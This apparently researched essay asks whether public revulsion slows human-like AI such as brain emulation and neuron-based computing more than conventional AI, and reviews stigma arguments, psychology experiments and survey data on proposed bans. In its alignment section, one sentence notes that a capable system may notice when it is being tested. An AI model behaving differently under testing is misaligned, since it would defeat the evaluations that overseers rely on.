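# Does moral backlash slow human-like AI more than alien-seeming AI?

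## The claim and the four steps it depends on

Developers can pursue advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with several kinds of machine, some of which resemble people far more than others. One kind computes with living human neurons, which technicians grow from stem cells, place on a chip covered with electrodes, and keep alive in warm nutrient fluid. The ordinary kind is a rack of graphics processors, the chips that train and run nearly all of today's AI. Someone who saw the two side by side might find the neurons disturbing and the processors dull.

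If the wider public reacted in the same way, moral backlash would fall hardest on AI designs that resemble people. Moral backlash here means public condemnation of a technology as wrong that is strong enough to affect how it is funded, regulated, staffed or used. Money and researchers would drift toward designs that offend less, and those designs might be harder to control. Whether this is a real danger depends on whether backlash slows human-like AI more than alien-seeming AI (AI whose parts, structure and appearance do not resemble a person), and on where the displaced money and researchers go. It also depends on what "human-like" means, because the term covers properties that often don't occur together.

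### Three senses of "human-like"

A machine can be human-like in its material, because it contains living human cells. It can be human-like in its structure, because its makers copied the organisation of a human brain, whatever the copy is made of. Or it can be human-like on the surface, because it talks, looks or behaves like a person, whatever its material or structure.

Biological computing, which means computing with living neurons, is the clearest case of human material. Researchers grow the neurons either as flat cultures on a chip or as brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional clusters of human brain cells. Electrodes deliver input as electrical pulses and record the cells' firing as output. Experimenters adjust the pulses based on how the cells respond, and over time the firing can change to suit a task. A few start-ups already sell or rent out these machines. The cells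 have no body or upbringing, and their wiring isn't copied from anyone's brain, although an organoid reproduces some features of early brain tissue.

Whole brain emulation is human-like in structure. It is software that would reproduce a particular brain's function by copying its structure in detail, and it is also called mind uploading when the aim is to copy a person. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* divides the job into recording the brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring, and building a digital model from both, and puts the worldwide workforce at a few hundred researchers. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and people who study the subject don't quite agree on what would count. Researcher Anders Sandberg's 2008 definition, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI*, requires a one-to-one model of the brain's function. *A case that whole brain emulation research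 is net harmful* requires a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long stretches of time. A rough copy could fall between the two definitions. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted that a cruder process would come first and yield "a distorted human-ish mind".

Brain-inspired AI, sometimes called neuromorphic AI, borrows principles from the brain without copying any individual brain. Companion chatbots (services that offer ongoing, person-like emotional interaction through conversation) and humanoid robots are human-like only on the surface. Either may run on the same software that is used to sort invoices.

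| Technology | Living human cells | Brain's structure | Person-like surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | No | Yes, in detail | Yes, if the copy is good |
| Biological computer | Yes | Slightly; organoids more than flat cultures | No |
| Brain-inspired AI | No | Some principles | Not necessarily |
| Companion chatbot | No | No | Yes, by design |
| Humanoid robot | No | No | Yes, in body and movement |
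| Large language model | No | Hardly | In conversation, yes |

Large language models are hard to classify. Developers train them to predict human writing, and then to answer as an assistant. Their design descends distantly from simplified models of the neuron, but it isn't copied from the wiring of a brain. Yet nearly all of their training data came from people, and they address the user in the first person. How human they seem also depends partly on product decisions, since the same model can play a girlfriend in one app and label files in the background of another.

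Ordinary people also disagree about whether language models are human-like or alien. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study of how people make sense of AI, one participant imagined an invisible friend who studies alongside a child through twelve years of school. Another called the talk of AI as a coworker "more a marketing ploy". A third described a cacophony of ten million personalities, probably with no overarching goal, and two participants brought up slavery. We cannot tell from interviews how common each view is. But the disagreement affects how to read all later evidence about public anger at AI, because anger at language models fits the fear if they count as human-like and is evidence against it if they count as alien.

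### The four steps

For the fear to come true, four things must happen:

1. People feel more revulsion toward human-like technology than toward technology that does a similar job without resembling a person.
2. That revulsion slows the human-like technology, through money, law, staff or customers.
3. The effort moves to less human-like designs (substitution), instead of disappearing, going abroad or carrying on under another name.
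4. The designs that gain are harder to align.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or humanity intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour they like, rather than writing the goals directly, and hope that what a system learns will carry over to untested situations. It may not, especially if the system is capable enough to notice when it is being tested. Resemblance to people is relevant because a mind that works like a human one might share some human motives from the start, or at least go wrong in ways that people recognise.

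Each step can fail while the others hold. People may tell a pollster that organoid computers disgust them and then do nothing. A law may ban the sale of a product but not the research behind it. A biologist who grows neurons cannot easily retrain as a chip designer, and a neuroscience funder who stops funding brain emulation may well spend the money on dementia research instead. If each step had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all four held would be about 24 percent.

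The argument could also fail if the public and the engineers care about different senses of "human-like". Hopes that resemblance will make AI safer rest mostly on structure, but the public may object to something else. If people object to biological computers because of the cells, alignment would lose little even if the whole field closed, since neurons in a dish don't carry anyone's values. If people object to the surface of companion chatbots, the company can drop the flirtatious persona and sell the same model as an office assistant, and whatever made the model hard to align will remain. Of the technologies in the table, only emulation combines a structure that might carry human motives with a prospect likely to upset people, and it is also the furthest from existing.

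### Miller's argument about stigma

In a May 2023 essay, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller developed the argument that revulsion slows technology, though he wrote about AI in general. He entered the essay in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy on how likely developers were to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, by 2043. Miller argued that forecasters concentrate on how hard the technical problem is and assume that talent and money will keep growing. He thought those resources were much more fragile than forecasters assume, because people who come to see an activity as evil shun everyone connected with it.

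Miller expected three main triggers for the backlash: unemployment, sex and violence. Unemployment might first hit white-collar workers, who have the education, savings and spare time to organise. People would be disgusted by erotic chatbots with the voice of a neighbour or an ex-lover, and by sexbots, which the public would come to see as slaves. Violence would come from hacked cars and assassination drones. Only the sexual trigger has much to do with resemblance to a person, since software can anger the workers it replaces without seeming human.

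The damage would then spread by association. AI researchers are used to prestige and can find good pay in games or cybersecurity, so Miller expected many to leave and potential recruits to stay away. Investors would treat AI as they treat tobacco or gambling, and a large company that owned a small AI laboratory would also be stigmatised, causing its share price to fall. Suppliers such as cloud providers, law firms and landlords would refuse the business. Governments could pass bans more easily once voters saw AGI research as evil, and could enforce them because colleagues and neighbours would report offenders. Miller modelled this on human cloning, where in his account bans followed stigma. In the discussion afterwards he conceded that he was quite unsure whether such instincts could work across billions of people.

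Several commenters doubted it. One expected misuse of narrow AI systems to cause outrage, but thought most of the danger lay elsewhere, so the resulting measures would be too weak and aimed at the wrong target. (A commenter in *Superintelligence 27*, a session of an online reading group on Bostrom's work, had earlier proposed exploiting the same confusion by using visible progress in robotics to make the public take AI risk more seriously, even though robotics was tangential to it.) Another commenter pointed out that Miller's sexual trigger should also have led to bans on the internet and video games, and thought cloning was a poor precedent. Cloning's gains were uncertain and its experiments hard to hide, whereas AI promises huge profits, runs on hardware that the entire economy needs, and is a much vaguer category than the use of human stem cells. Miller replied that the huge profits were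 speculative, and that a public that had come to condemn AI would not believe in them.

A legislature can define "contains living human neurons" in a sentence. It would struggle to define "artificial intelligence" as clearly, though it might be able to define the buildings and chips that AI uses. So even if people disliked both routes equally, a ban on the route that uses human cells would be easier to draft and enforce.

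Trevor Klee, in an entry for an earlier contest, had used an analogy with nuclear power to reach a conclusion close to Miller's. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but the United States authorised no new reactor construction between that year and 2012, while its electricity sales roughly doubled. Klee expected a well-publicised accident with a middling AI system to delay AGI by decades in the same way. If the analogy is sound, it supports the claim that revulsion slows technology but weakens the claim that human likeness provokes that revulsion, since a reactor looks nothing like a person.

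### Who holds which step

No author seems to have argued for all four steps together. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) comes closest, with two separate discussions that would make up much of the argument if combined.

One discussion concerns genetic selection for intelligence. Bostrom distinguishes delay caused by fear that the technology will fail, which leads to demands for safety tests, from delay caused by fear that it will succeed. He expected moral and religious objections to hold some countries back only temporarily, because they would have strong reasons to follow once others had results to show. In the other discussion, he asks whether to promote whole brain emulation as a safer route than AI, but does not consider public revulsion. He grants that emulations would be more likely to have human-like motives, but doubts how much safety that buys, since humans can be selfish and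 cruel.

Bostrom's view also conflicts with any simple rule that less human-like AI is harder to align. Daniel Eth, who compared AI built from scratch, brain-inspired AI and emulation in 2017, reports that Bostrom considered brain-inspired AI the least safe of the three. Bostrom predicted in The Conversation that work on emulation would probably lead to brain-inspired AI before emulation itself succeeded. On this view, a backlash that drove researchers away from copying brains altogether might do some good.

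Others hold that human-like designs would be easier to align. *Biological superintelligence* presents brain-like architecture as a solution to AI safety, whether or not it uses organic tissue. The Foresight Institute's report *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* starts from the idea that an emulation would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, however, calls the safety case weak and doubts that emulations will ever compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that the partial emulations developed on the way to a full one would give AI developers dangerous capabilities.

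The workshop report also comes closest to stating that revulsion already holds emulation back. One speaker, Lisa Thiergart, raised "regulatory and moral bottlenecks", and the report mentions that science fiction tends to cast emulation as a villain. But most of the obstacles it lists are more mundane and seem to reflect embarrassment more than disgust: scarce money, a preference for short-term projects, sceptical neuroscientists, and the damage that the billion-dollar Human Brain Project did to the field's credibility.

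The step with the fewest defenders is the shift of effort from human-like to alien-seeming designs. Miller expected stigmatised researchers to leave AI, not to move to a different kind of AI. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines the opposite shift. In its fictional scenario, governments ban every system more advanced than the leading one of 2030, and a company called OpenMind pursues emulation, having already emulated the nervous systems of flies, mice and rhesus monkeys. The public does not recoil. Its attitudes follow political tribalism and the expectation that emulations will be useful, much as people have long ignored or denied the consciousness of animals. Though invented, the scenario suggests that effort could shift in either direction, depending on which designs the law has not yet restricted.

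## Experiments on human likeness, disgust and moral judgment

Psychologists can directly test the first of the four steps, whether human-like technology provokes more revulsion. They usually show volunteers a robot or a vignette (a very short story) about a machine, then collect ratings of unease or wrongness. Hardly any psychologists seem to have compared a human-like AI with an alien-seeming one, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on related questions. Several of these suggest that resemblance to humans matters less than what people believe is going on inside the machine.

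### How a machine looks

*The Uncanny Valley*, a 1970 essay by the roboticist Masahiro Mori (authorised English translation, 2012), introduced the field's best-known idea, which began as a hunch. Mori proposed that people warm to machines as they become more human-like, but only up to a point. In his account, people are indifferent to a factory robot arm and charmed by a toy robot with a face and limbs, but they shudder at something that looks almost human. Liking returns only when the resemblance is complete. His main example was a prosthetic hand with realistic veins and fingernails, which becomes eerie when a handshake reveals that it is cold and limp. He thought movement made the effect stronger, and described a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, with 29 pairs of artificial face muscles, whose smile turned creepy at half speed.

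Human likeness is an advantage along most of Mori's curve and becomes a liability only near the end. Because of this dip, Mori advised designers to settle for moderate likeness or choose an openly nonhuman design. He gave the example of spectacles, which look nothing like eyeballs but can still be charming. A robot company that took this advice would change only the casing and would not move money or researchers to another kind of AI.

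Studies of real robots have mostly tested machines with low to medium human likeness. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier results), combines 49 studies in which 3,556 people rated robots for human likeness and likeability, usually on five-point scales. At low to medium likeness, people preferred the more human-like robots. The studies included too few highly human-like robots to show whether liking drops sharply at higher likeness. The median likeness score was 2.61 and the highest was 4.14. No robot averaged below 2.63 for likeability. Half the samples had 21 people or fewer, and most samples consisted mainly of students and university staff.

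Researchers who use pictures can get closer to the human end of the scale, because they can morph an image in small steps. *The Topography of the Uncanny Valley and Individuals' Need for Structure* reports two such experiments, with 226 and 336 people, which confirmed the dip. For *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022) screened 468 studies, included 72, and also found a significant effect. So the valley is probably real for faces and bodies, although its cause is still disputed.

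One leading explanation of the uncanny valley has little to do with humanity. In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) had 136 people rate ten classes of images and compared the ratings with the predictions of nine kinds of theory. The results favoured configural processing, the way viewers take in the arrangement of a familiar thing's parts. When the arrangement is slightly off, the thing looks cold and eerie, and this can happen with animals as well as people. If this fully explains the uncanny valley, the effect hardly bears on most of the technologies that might provoke a moral backlash. A dish of neurons and an emulation without an avatar have no faces to get wrong. Humanoid robots do have faces, but their makers can follow Mori's advice.

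A disturbing face can still affect moral judgment. In *Moral Uncanny Valley* (2021), Michael Laakasuo, Jussi Palomäki and Nils Köbis ran two experiments in which people judged identical choices, some based on a moral rule and others on the best consequences. People rated a choice as less moral when a human-looking robot made it than when a human or a plainly mechanical robot did. The researchers called this a first indication, and participants judged only the decisions, not whether such robots should be built. But if the effect holds up, a company whose human-looking machine hurts someone may face more anger than a competitor whose machine looks mechanical.

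### Machines that seem to feel

A robot's looks may unsettle people mainly because of what they lead people to believe about it. Psychologists who study mind perception distinguish experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear, from agency, the capacity to plan and act. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) argued that a human-like robot is unnerving because seeing its face makes people think it can feel. They tested the idea in three small experiments around Cambridge, Massachusetts.

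In one experiment, researchers recruited 120 people in subway stations and dining halls and showed them a twelve-second video of Kaspar, a lifelike robot. Some saw its face, and others saw it from behind, with the wiring exposed. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), average unease was low in both groups, but higher among those who saw the face (1.77) than among those who saw the wiring (1.32). Those who saw the face also thought the robot more capable of feeling, though no more capable of planning, and people who thought it more capable of feeling tended to be more uneasy. One weakness of the experiment is that the experimenters knew which video each person was watching.

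A machine without any face provoked a much stronger reaction. Gray and Wegner gave 45 people a description of a supercomputer. Unease averaged 1.22 when the computer was merely powerful and about the same, 1.36, when it could plan and control itself. When it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, the average was 3.27. In the remaining experiment, 44 people read about a man, and a man who could feel nothing disturbed them more (2.88) than a normal man (1.88) or one who could not plan (1.98). So people expect humans to feel and computers not to, and they are uneasy when either expectation is wrong, rather than being unsettled by humanity itself.

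The supercomputer result applies to both human-like and alien-seeming AI. Even a rack of graphics processors could become unnerving if people came to believe that it suffers. Emulation seems most likely to unnerve people for this reason, since a successful copy of a person would have to feel, or at least would insist that it did. Biological computers fall somewhere in between, because most people have no settled view of whether a cluster of neurons feels anything and might form one from a single vivid news story. Gray and Wegner expected that a sophisticated chatbot that conveys emotions might be unnerving, but companion chatbots have since found customers who want them to convey emotions.

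Later experiments support the basic finding but suggest a smaller effect. In the original experiment, about fifteen people read each description, and the gap between the feeling supercomputer and the ordinary one was more than four standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average). Effects in psychology are almost never that large. In a 2020 experiment by Markus Appel and colleagues, people rated a robot that could feel 1.08 standard deviations eerier than a simple tool robot, which is still a large effect. Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024) report this figure in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* and used it to plan their own work. According to the summary in *Mind reading machines* of studies that compare the two capacities, people accept machines with experience less readily than machines with agency and often find them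 eerier.

Grundke and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one with 391 German speakers and one with 617 Americans. Each participant read about either a tool robot or a robot that could think and feel. The robot with a mind put people off more, relative to the tool, if they already had negative attitudes to robots, and less if they enjoyed complex technology. Because this robot could both think and feel, the experiments can't show which ability people objected to. They do suggest that a feeling machine would divide the public roughly according to existing attitudes to robots and technology, instead of disgusting everybody.

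The same experiments are relevant to another explanation, that people resent machines that threaten human distinctiveness. Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler argued in 2017 that sophisticated machines challenge humanity's view of itself as the "pride of creation", particularly in Western countries. If so, strong believers in a single god should be especially uneasy about a robot with a mind, because they tend to regard humans as set apart from the rest of creation. Grundke and colleagues got mixed results for religiosity, so the explanation remains open. Even if it is correct, alien-seeming AI would not escape much of the resentment, because people who are proud of human reasoning have as much reason to resent a data centre that reasons better than them as a robot that looks human.

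### Objections to machines that are not human enough

A second body of research suggests the opposite. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put people in a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some rode in a car that could control its own steering and speed, and some rode in the same self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. People trusted the humanised car most, according to their own reports and to behavioural and physiological measures. The experiment shows that a few human features can make a machine more welcome, but trust is different from moral approval. A passenger might trust a car to drive well and still think it wrong to put taxi drivers out of work.

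*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, reports nine studies that show moral objections to unfeeling machines more plainly. Participants disliked machines making moral choices, including life-and-death ones, in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the choices turned out well. They objected partly because they thought machines could neither fully think nor fully feel. They objected somewhat less when Bigman and Gray described a machine as more able to feel or more expert, or limited it to giving advice, but their resistance was hard to remove.

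Kurt Gray thus found both that people recoil from a computer that feels and that they object to an unfeeling one making moral decisions. These findings are compatible if people's reactions depend on the machine's job. A supercomputer doesn't need to feel fear to do its work, so one that does is just creepy. But someone whose parole or surgery depends on a machine may want it to understand what suffering is. *Psychological Factors Underlying Attitudes Toward AI Tools* (2023), a review of the wider literature by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, identifies five sources of resistance: people see AI as opaque, emotionless, rigid, too autonomous, and not a member of the human group. Alien-seeming AI is open to all five objections. A more human-like design could reduce some of them but might provoke the unease that Gray and Wegner measured.

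Much of this work also concerns users, or people imagining themselves as users, but moral backlash can come from people who never use the product. A lonely customer may like a chatbot because it seems to care, while the customer's sister may find the relationship obscene. Experiments on trust and adoption measure the customer's reaction but not the sister's, so they probably understate how much condemnation a human-like product can attract.

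Language models are relevant to both lines of research, but the evidence on them is thin. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 1,108 Americans each rated about seven AI systems, and six living things or objects for comparison, on agency, experience and moral standing. On average, they rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's. If Gray and Wegner are right that machines that seem to feel unnerve people, a chatbot rated this low should unnerve very few, however well it talks. On this measure, the public seems to group language models with alien-seeming machines. However, the survey measured beliefs about minds, not disgust, and those beliefs could shift as people spend more time with systems that talk fluently about their own feelings.

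Myra Cheng, Sunny Yu and Dan Jurafsky measured how human-like the tone of chatbot replies was in *HumT DumT* (2025), and found that people preferred the less human-like reply in many contexts. This preference is not the same as moral condemnation, but it does suggest that developers would lose little by dropping the human-like persona.

### How people judge mind uploading

Emulation is the technology that combines feeling, planning and a blurred boundary between human and machine. A group at the University of Helsinki, led by Michael Laakasuo, seems to have done most of the experimental work on how people judge it. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, reported four studies with a total of 952 participants. Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, studied another 1,007 people. *Would you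 exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) uses the same 1,007 participants. The average age matches to two decimal places, and the researchers acknowledge that they collected the data as part of the earlier study. The three papers therefore cover 1,959 people.

All the participants read a version of a story that goes back to the roboticist Hans Moravec. A scientist puts tiny machines into his body. They travel to his brain and replace his neurons one at a time, and a computer receives a copy of what each neuron did. After replacing the last neuron, the machines shut down, his body drops to the floor, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate nine or ten statements, for example that the scientist had acted irresponsibly or that what he did should be illegal. The researchers averaged the answers into a single score for approval or disapproval.

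| Participants | Number | What the story varied | More disapproving | More approving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US online workers | 268 | Nothing | People who value purity; religious people | Science fiction fans | Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018 |
| Finnish library visitors | 160 | Where the mind ended up | People who value purity | Science fiction fans | Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018 |
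| Finnish library visitors | 221 | Whether the heart stopped; whether the story told how the upload felt | People who value purity; people prone to sexual disgust | Science fiction fans; people anxious about death | Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018 |
| Finnish students | 303 | Nothing | People who value purity; people prone to sexual disgust | Science fiction fans | Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018 |
| English speakers online | 1,007 | Nothing | People prone to sexual disgust; conservatives; believers in an afterlife | Utilitarians; Machiavellians | Laakasuo and colleagues, 2021; *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* |

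Only the two library experiments changed the story, and none of the changes made a significant difference. In one, the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android body, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The researchers expected readers to be more tolerant of the android and the chimpanzee because they are more similar to humans. A theory of revulsion toward human likeness would predict the opposite, and neither prediction came true. However, only forty people read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the other experiment, the scientist swallowed a capsule instead of injecting the machines as he had in earlier versions, in case readers had been reacting to the needle. The versions also varied whether his heart stopped and whether the story described what the upload felt like to him.

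Laakasuo and colleagues concluded that people condemn the act of transferring a mind, whatever the mind goes into. The data fit this conclusion but can't establish it, because every participant read a story about uploading, and none read a comparison story about ordinary AI or another strange medical procedure. Some may have objected to the recklessness of experimenting on oneself, and might have objected just as much to a scientist who injected himself with an untested vaccine.

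Disapproval varied more with the reader than with the story. The trait most consistently linked to it was concern for purity, which here covers decency, chastity and the sacred. In the American sample, each additional point on the seven-point purity scale went with about a quarter of a point more disapproval, after controlling for religiosity and interest in science fiction. The link appeared in all four of the 2018 studies, though it was weaker among the students.

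People more prone to sexual disgust also disapproved more of mind uploading, in the three samples where the researchers measured it. The scale covers reactions to things like overhearing strangers having sex, which have no obvious connection with copying a brain. In the 2021 sample, sexual disgust had a correlation of −0.32 with approval, accounting for about a tenth of the variation between people. Disgust at germs and dirt had a much weaker link or none, so readers were probably not treating the tiny machines as an infection. Laakasuo and colleagues speculated that people who are easily disgusted by sex dislike treating a person as an object, and that uploading seems to do this to the mind. Conservatism, a simpler possible explanation, was separately linked to disapproval in the 2021 data and did not account for the link with sexual disgust.

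Religion predicted disapproval less consistently. Religious Americans disapproved more even after the researchers controlled for purity, but in the first Finnish library sample, the effect of religiosity disappeared once the researchers controlled for moral attitudes. In the 2023 analysis, the researchers examined specific beliefs instead. On the seven-point approval scale, people who thought that the soul or personality ends at death averaged 4.58, people who were unsure averaged 4.21, and people who believed in some kind of afterlife averaged 3.91. Those who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved somewhat less. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the results need to be tested in a new sample before anyone relies on them.

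In the second library experiment, by contrast, people who feared death more approved of the upload slightly more, perhaps because they saw it as a way to go on living, although the link weakened when the researchers added disgust to the analysis. The result for suicide is harder to interpret. As Laakasuo and colleagues described their scale, higher scores meant greater approval of suicide, and higher scores went with approval of uploading. Yet they concluded that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading, which is the reverse of what they found unless they described the scale wrongly. The result also lost statistical significance when they added moral attitudes to the analysis, so it is weak evidence either way.

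Interest in science fiction predicted approval in every sample where the researchers measured it, with a strength similar to that of purity. Familiarity may make the idea less shocking, in which case condemnation would fade as the technology became better known. Or people who find uploading attractive may seek out stories about it. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, which matters for predicting whether revulsion would slow emulation over decades.

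The 2021 study tested whether uploading appeals most to selfish and manipulative people. Laakasuo and colleagues had predicted in advance that people with psychopathic traits would approve of it, but the link was weak and vanished after a small change to the statistical model. They then tried Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative outlook, and found a steadier link. Its simple correlation with approval was 0.18, or about 3 percent of the variation between people, so approval is a poor sign that someone is manipulative. Utilitarianism, here the willingness to harm one person to save several in imaginary dilemmas, had a correlation of 0.26. If condemnation drove people away from emulation research, it might drive away the squeamish and the conventionally moral first, and leave the work to those who care less what others think. The study gives only slight support for that worry, since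 its participants were ordinary members of the public who were not being recruited for such work.

On average, participants reacted mildly to a story in which a scientist destroys his own brain. The three group averages in the 2023 analysis have a mean of about 4.2, just on the approving side of the scale's midpoint. The 2018 researchers also had people rate how dirty or disgusting they found his behaviour, with 7 as the strongest reaction and 1 as none. The averages were 2.9 in the American sample and 2.7 in the second library sample.

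### Whether disgust causes condemnation

These correlations don't show whether disgust makes people condemn uploading or merely accompanies disapproval they would have felt anyway. The difference matters for forecasting backlash. If disgust causes the condemnation, developers could reduce opposition with less gruesome imagery, for example by scanning a brain instead of dissolving it. If people object for other reasons, such as a belief in souls, changing the imagery won't help much.

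Psychologists disagree about how closely disgust and purity are linked. Some hold that purity is a separate moral system with disgust as its characteristic emotion. The critics discussed in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* doubt that the link is so special. They have a point, because people call many moral violations disgusting, including ones that involve nothing impure, such as tax fraud, which does not usually make them feel sick.

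Experiments that induce disgust have mostly given weak support to the idea that it drives moral judgment. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled 50 of them in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). Disgust from an unrelated source, such as a foul smell, made judgments harsher by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and even that effect disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Any effect may be stronger for moderate violations. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, researchers found that inducing an emotion changed judgments of these most, and used only moderate violations in a follow-up with 61 students. Mind uploading is rated near the middle of the scale, so unrelated disgust might also affect how people judge it. Disgust at the technology itself could have more influence, but nobody has isolated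 it in the mind-upload studies.

### From a rating to a campaign

Even a strong causal effect on ratings would fall far short of the backlash that Miller described, in which employees resign and suppliers refuse business. Participants read a story alone, click a number and collect a small payment. They risk nothing by disapproving, and no employer or party leader argues with them. The scientist in the story harms nobody but himself, and the procedure works, whereas a real emulation company would have investors, neighbours, failed experiments and perhaps patients who wanted the treatment. The statement most relevant to politics is that the scientist's act should be illegal, but the researchers averaged it with statements about how moral he was, so the overall score doesn't show how many people would support a ban.

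The people most likely to organise are also hard to see in average ratings. The disgust ratings had a standard deviation of 1.7 or 1.8, so some participants must have felt a great deal of disgust while many felt little or none. A small, angry and well-organised minority can influence a legislature more than a large, indifferent majority can. The samples probably underrepresented such people. Laakasuo and colleagues described their participants as likely to be more curious and open-minded than the general population, and about two-thirds of the 2021 participants were atheists or agnostics. Churchgoers, whose churches have the members and money to sustain a campaign, were barely represented in the data.

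Polls about bans are closer to political action, but answering a poll also takes little effort and no sacrifice. A better experiment would describe the same advance in AI to everyone, but tell some participants that it runs on a copied human brain, others that it runs on living neurons, and the rest that it runs on processors in a data centre. The researchers would then ask participants to sign a petition against the project under their own names, or to give part of their payment to a campaign against it. If the data centre version drew as much opposition as the copied brain, the fear of a greater backlash against human-like AI would fail at its first step, however disgusting people found the copied brain.

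## What surveys show about banning different kinds of AI

The closest substitute for that experiment is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of Americans, run by the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to animals and digital minds. The survey covers bans on AI that is smarter than people, AI that could feel, and combinations of humans and machines. Most people with an opinion supported each ban. Support was about seven percentage points higher for banning feeling machines and human-machine combinations than for banning smarter-than-human AI. This gap fits the fear, but it has several other possible explanations.

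### The sample and the results

The institute surveyed 3,500 adults in three waves. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) covers the first wave, which 1,232 people answered in late 2021. The main 2023 wave had 1,169 respondents. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) covers a supplement, which 1,099 people answered between May and July 2023.

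The researchers recruited from online panels, whose members have signed up to answer questionnaires, and weighted the answers to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. If too few people without a degree took part, for example, each one who did counted for slightly more. With samples of this size, a percentage should be within about three points of the figure for the whole population 19 times out of 20. That margin assumes a random sample of the population, which a panel only approximates.

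| Proposed ban | Support in late 2021 | Support in the mid-2023 supplement |
|---|---|---|
| AI smarter than humans | No figure | 63% |
| Data centres able to train such AI | No figure | 64% |
| Sentient AI | 58% | 69–70% |
| AI-enhanced humans | 63% | 71% |
| Robot-human hybrids | 65% | 72% |

All the 2023 figures in the table come from the supplement. The institute has given the figure for sentient AI as both 69 and 70 percent, presumably because of rounding. "Sentient" here means able to have good and bad experiences, such as happiness and suffering. The percentages count everyone who agreed at least somewhat with a statement supporting the ban, and leave out people who had no opinion.

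### Where the seven-point gap might come from

Support averages 63.5 percent for the first two bans and about 71 percent for the other three. Each of those three has between five and nine points more support than either of the first two.

The differences between these percentages are unlikely to be due to chance. If different people had answered each question, the margin of error on the difference between two percentages would be about four points, or about 4.4 if a fifth of the sample had no opinion on each question. The true margin is probably smaller, because the same people answered all five questions and those who favour one ban tend to favour others.

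The missing opinions could also affect how the two bans compare. Suppose 10 percent of respondents had no opinion about smarter-than-human AI and 20 percent had none about robot-human hybrids. The two bans would then have almost equal support among all adults, at 57 and 58 percent. The 10 and 20 percent figures are invented, but more people could plausibly have had no opinion about hybrids.

Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey. The supplement includes a check for this habit. In it, 71 percent agreed with a statement supporting government regulation that slows AI development, and 37 percent agreed with a statement opposing the same regulation. These figures add up to 108 percent, but they could not exceed 100 percent if everyone had answered consistently. In the simplest model, 8 percent of people agreed with both statements out of habit, and support among everyone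 else was about 68 percent.

All five ban statements began with "I support" or its equivalent, so habitual agreement probably inflated support for all of them. It could have created the gap only if it was much more common on some questions than on others. If underlying support for all five bans was equal and 8 percent of people agreed out of habit with the first two, about 27 percent would have had to agree out of habit with the other three. People agree more readily when they have no firm view, but a difference that large seems unlikely.

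The surrounding questions are a more plausible explanation. In the main 2023 wave, 62 percent supported banning sentient AI, as Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026). In the supplement, support was seven or eight points higher. The main survey concentrated on moral questions about sentient machines and the supplement on risk and safety, and the researchers repeated some questions partly to see what difference this made. Chance could account for about four points of the change. So the context of a question may shift support for a ban by nearly as much as the gap between the two groups. If we used the main wave's figure, support for banning sentient AI would be a point lower than support for banning smarter-than-human AI. But that comparison would be unfair too, because support for banning smarter-than-human AI might also have been lower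 in the main survey.

Small differences in wording probably matter less. Of the five statements, only the one about smarter-than-human AI lacked the word "global", but it drew almost the same support as the one about data centres.

### What people thought they were banning

Even if the gap is real, it isn't quite a gap between human-like AI and alien-seeming AI. An AI-enhanced human is a person, and someone may object to enhancing people for the same reasons they object to doping in sport or editing the genes of embryos. A sentient machine need not contain human cells, copy a brain or look human. Gray and Wegner's supercomputer that could feel disturbed people far more than an ordinary one, though it had no human features apart from its feelings.

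Robot-human hybrids are the survey item closest to biological computing with human cells, but the phrase suggests a cyborg more than a dish of neurons wired to a chip. The researchers didn't define hybrids or enhanced humans, and some respondents may have pictured a cyborg soldier. Presumably few pictured a patient with an AI-powered hearing aid, since it's unlikely that 71 percent of Americans would want to ban those. The researchers didn't ask about banning biological computers, companion chatbots or humanoid robots.

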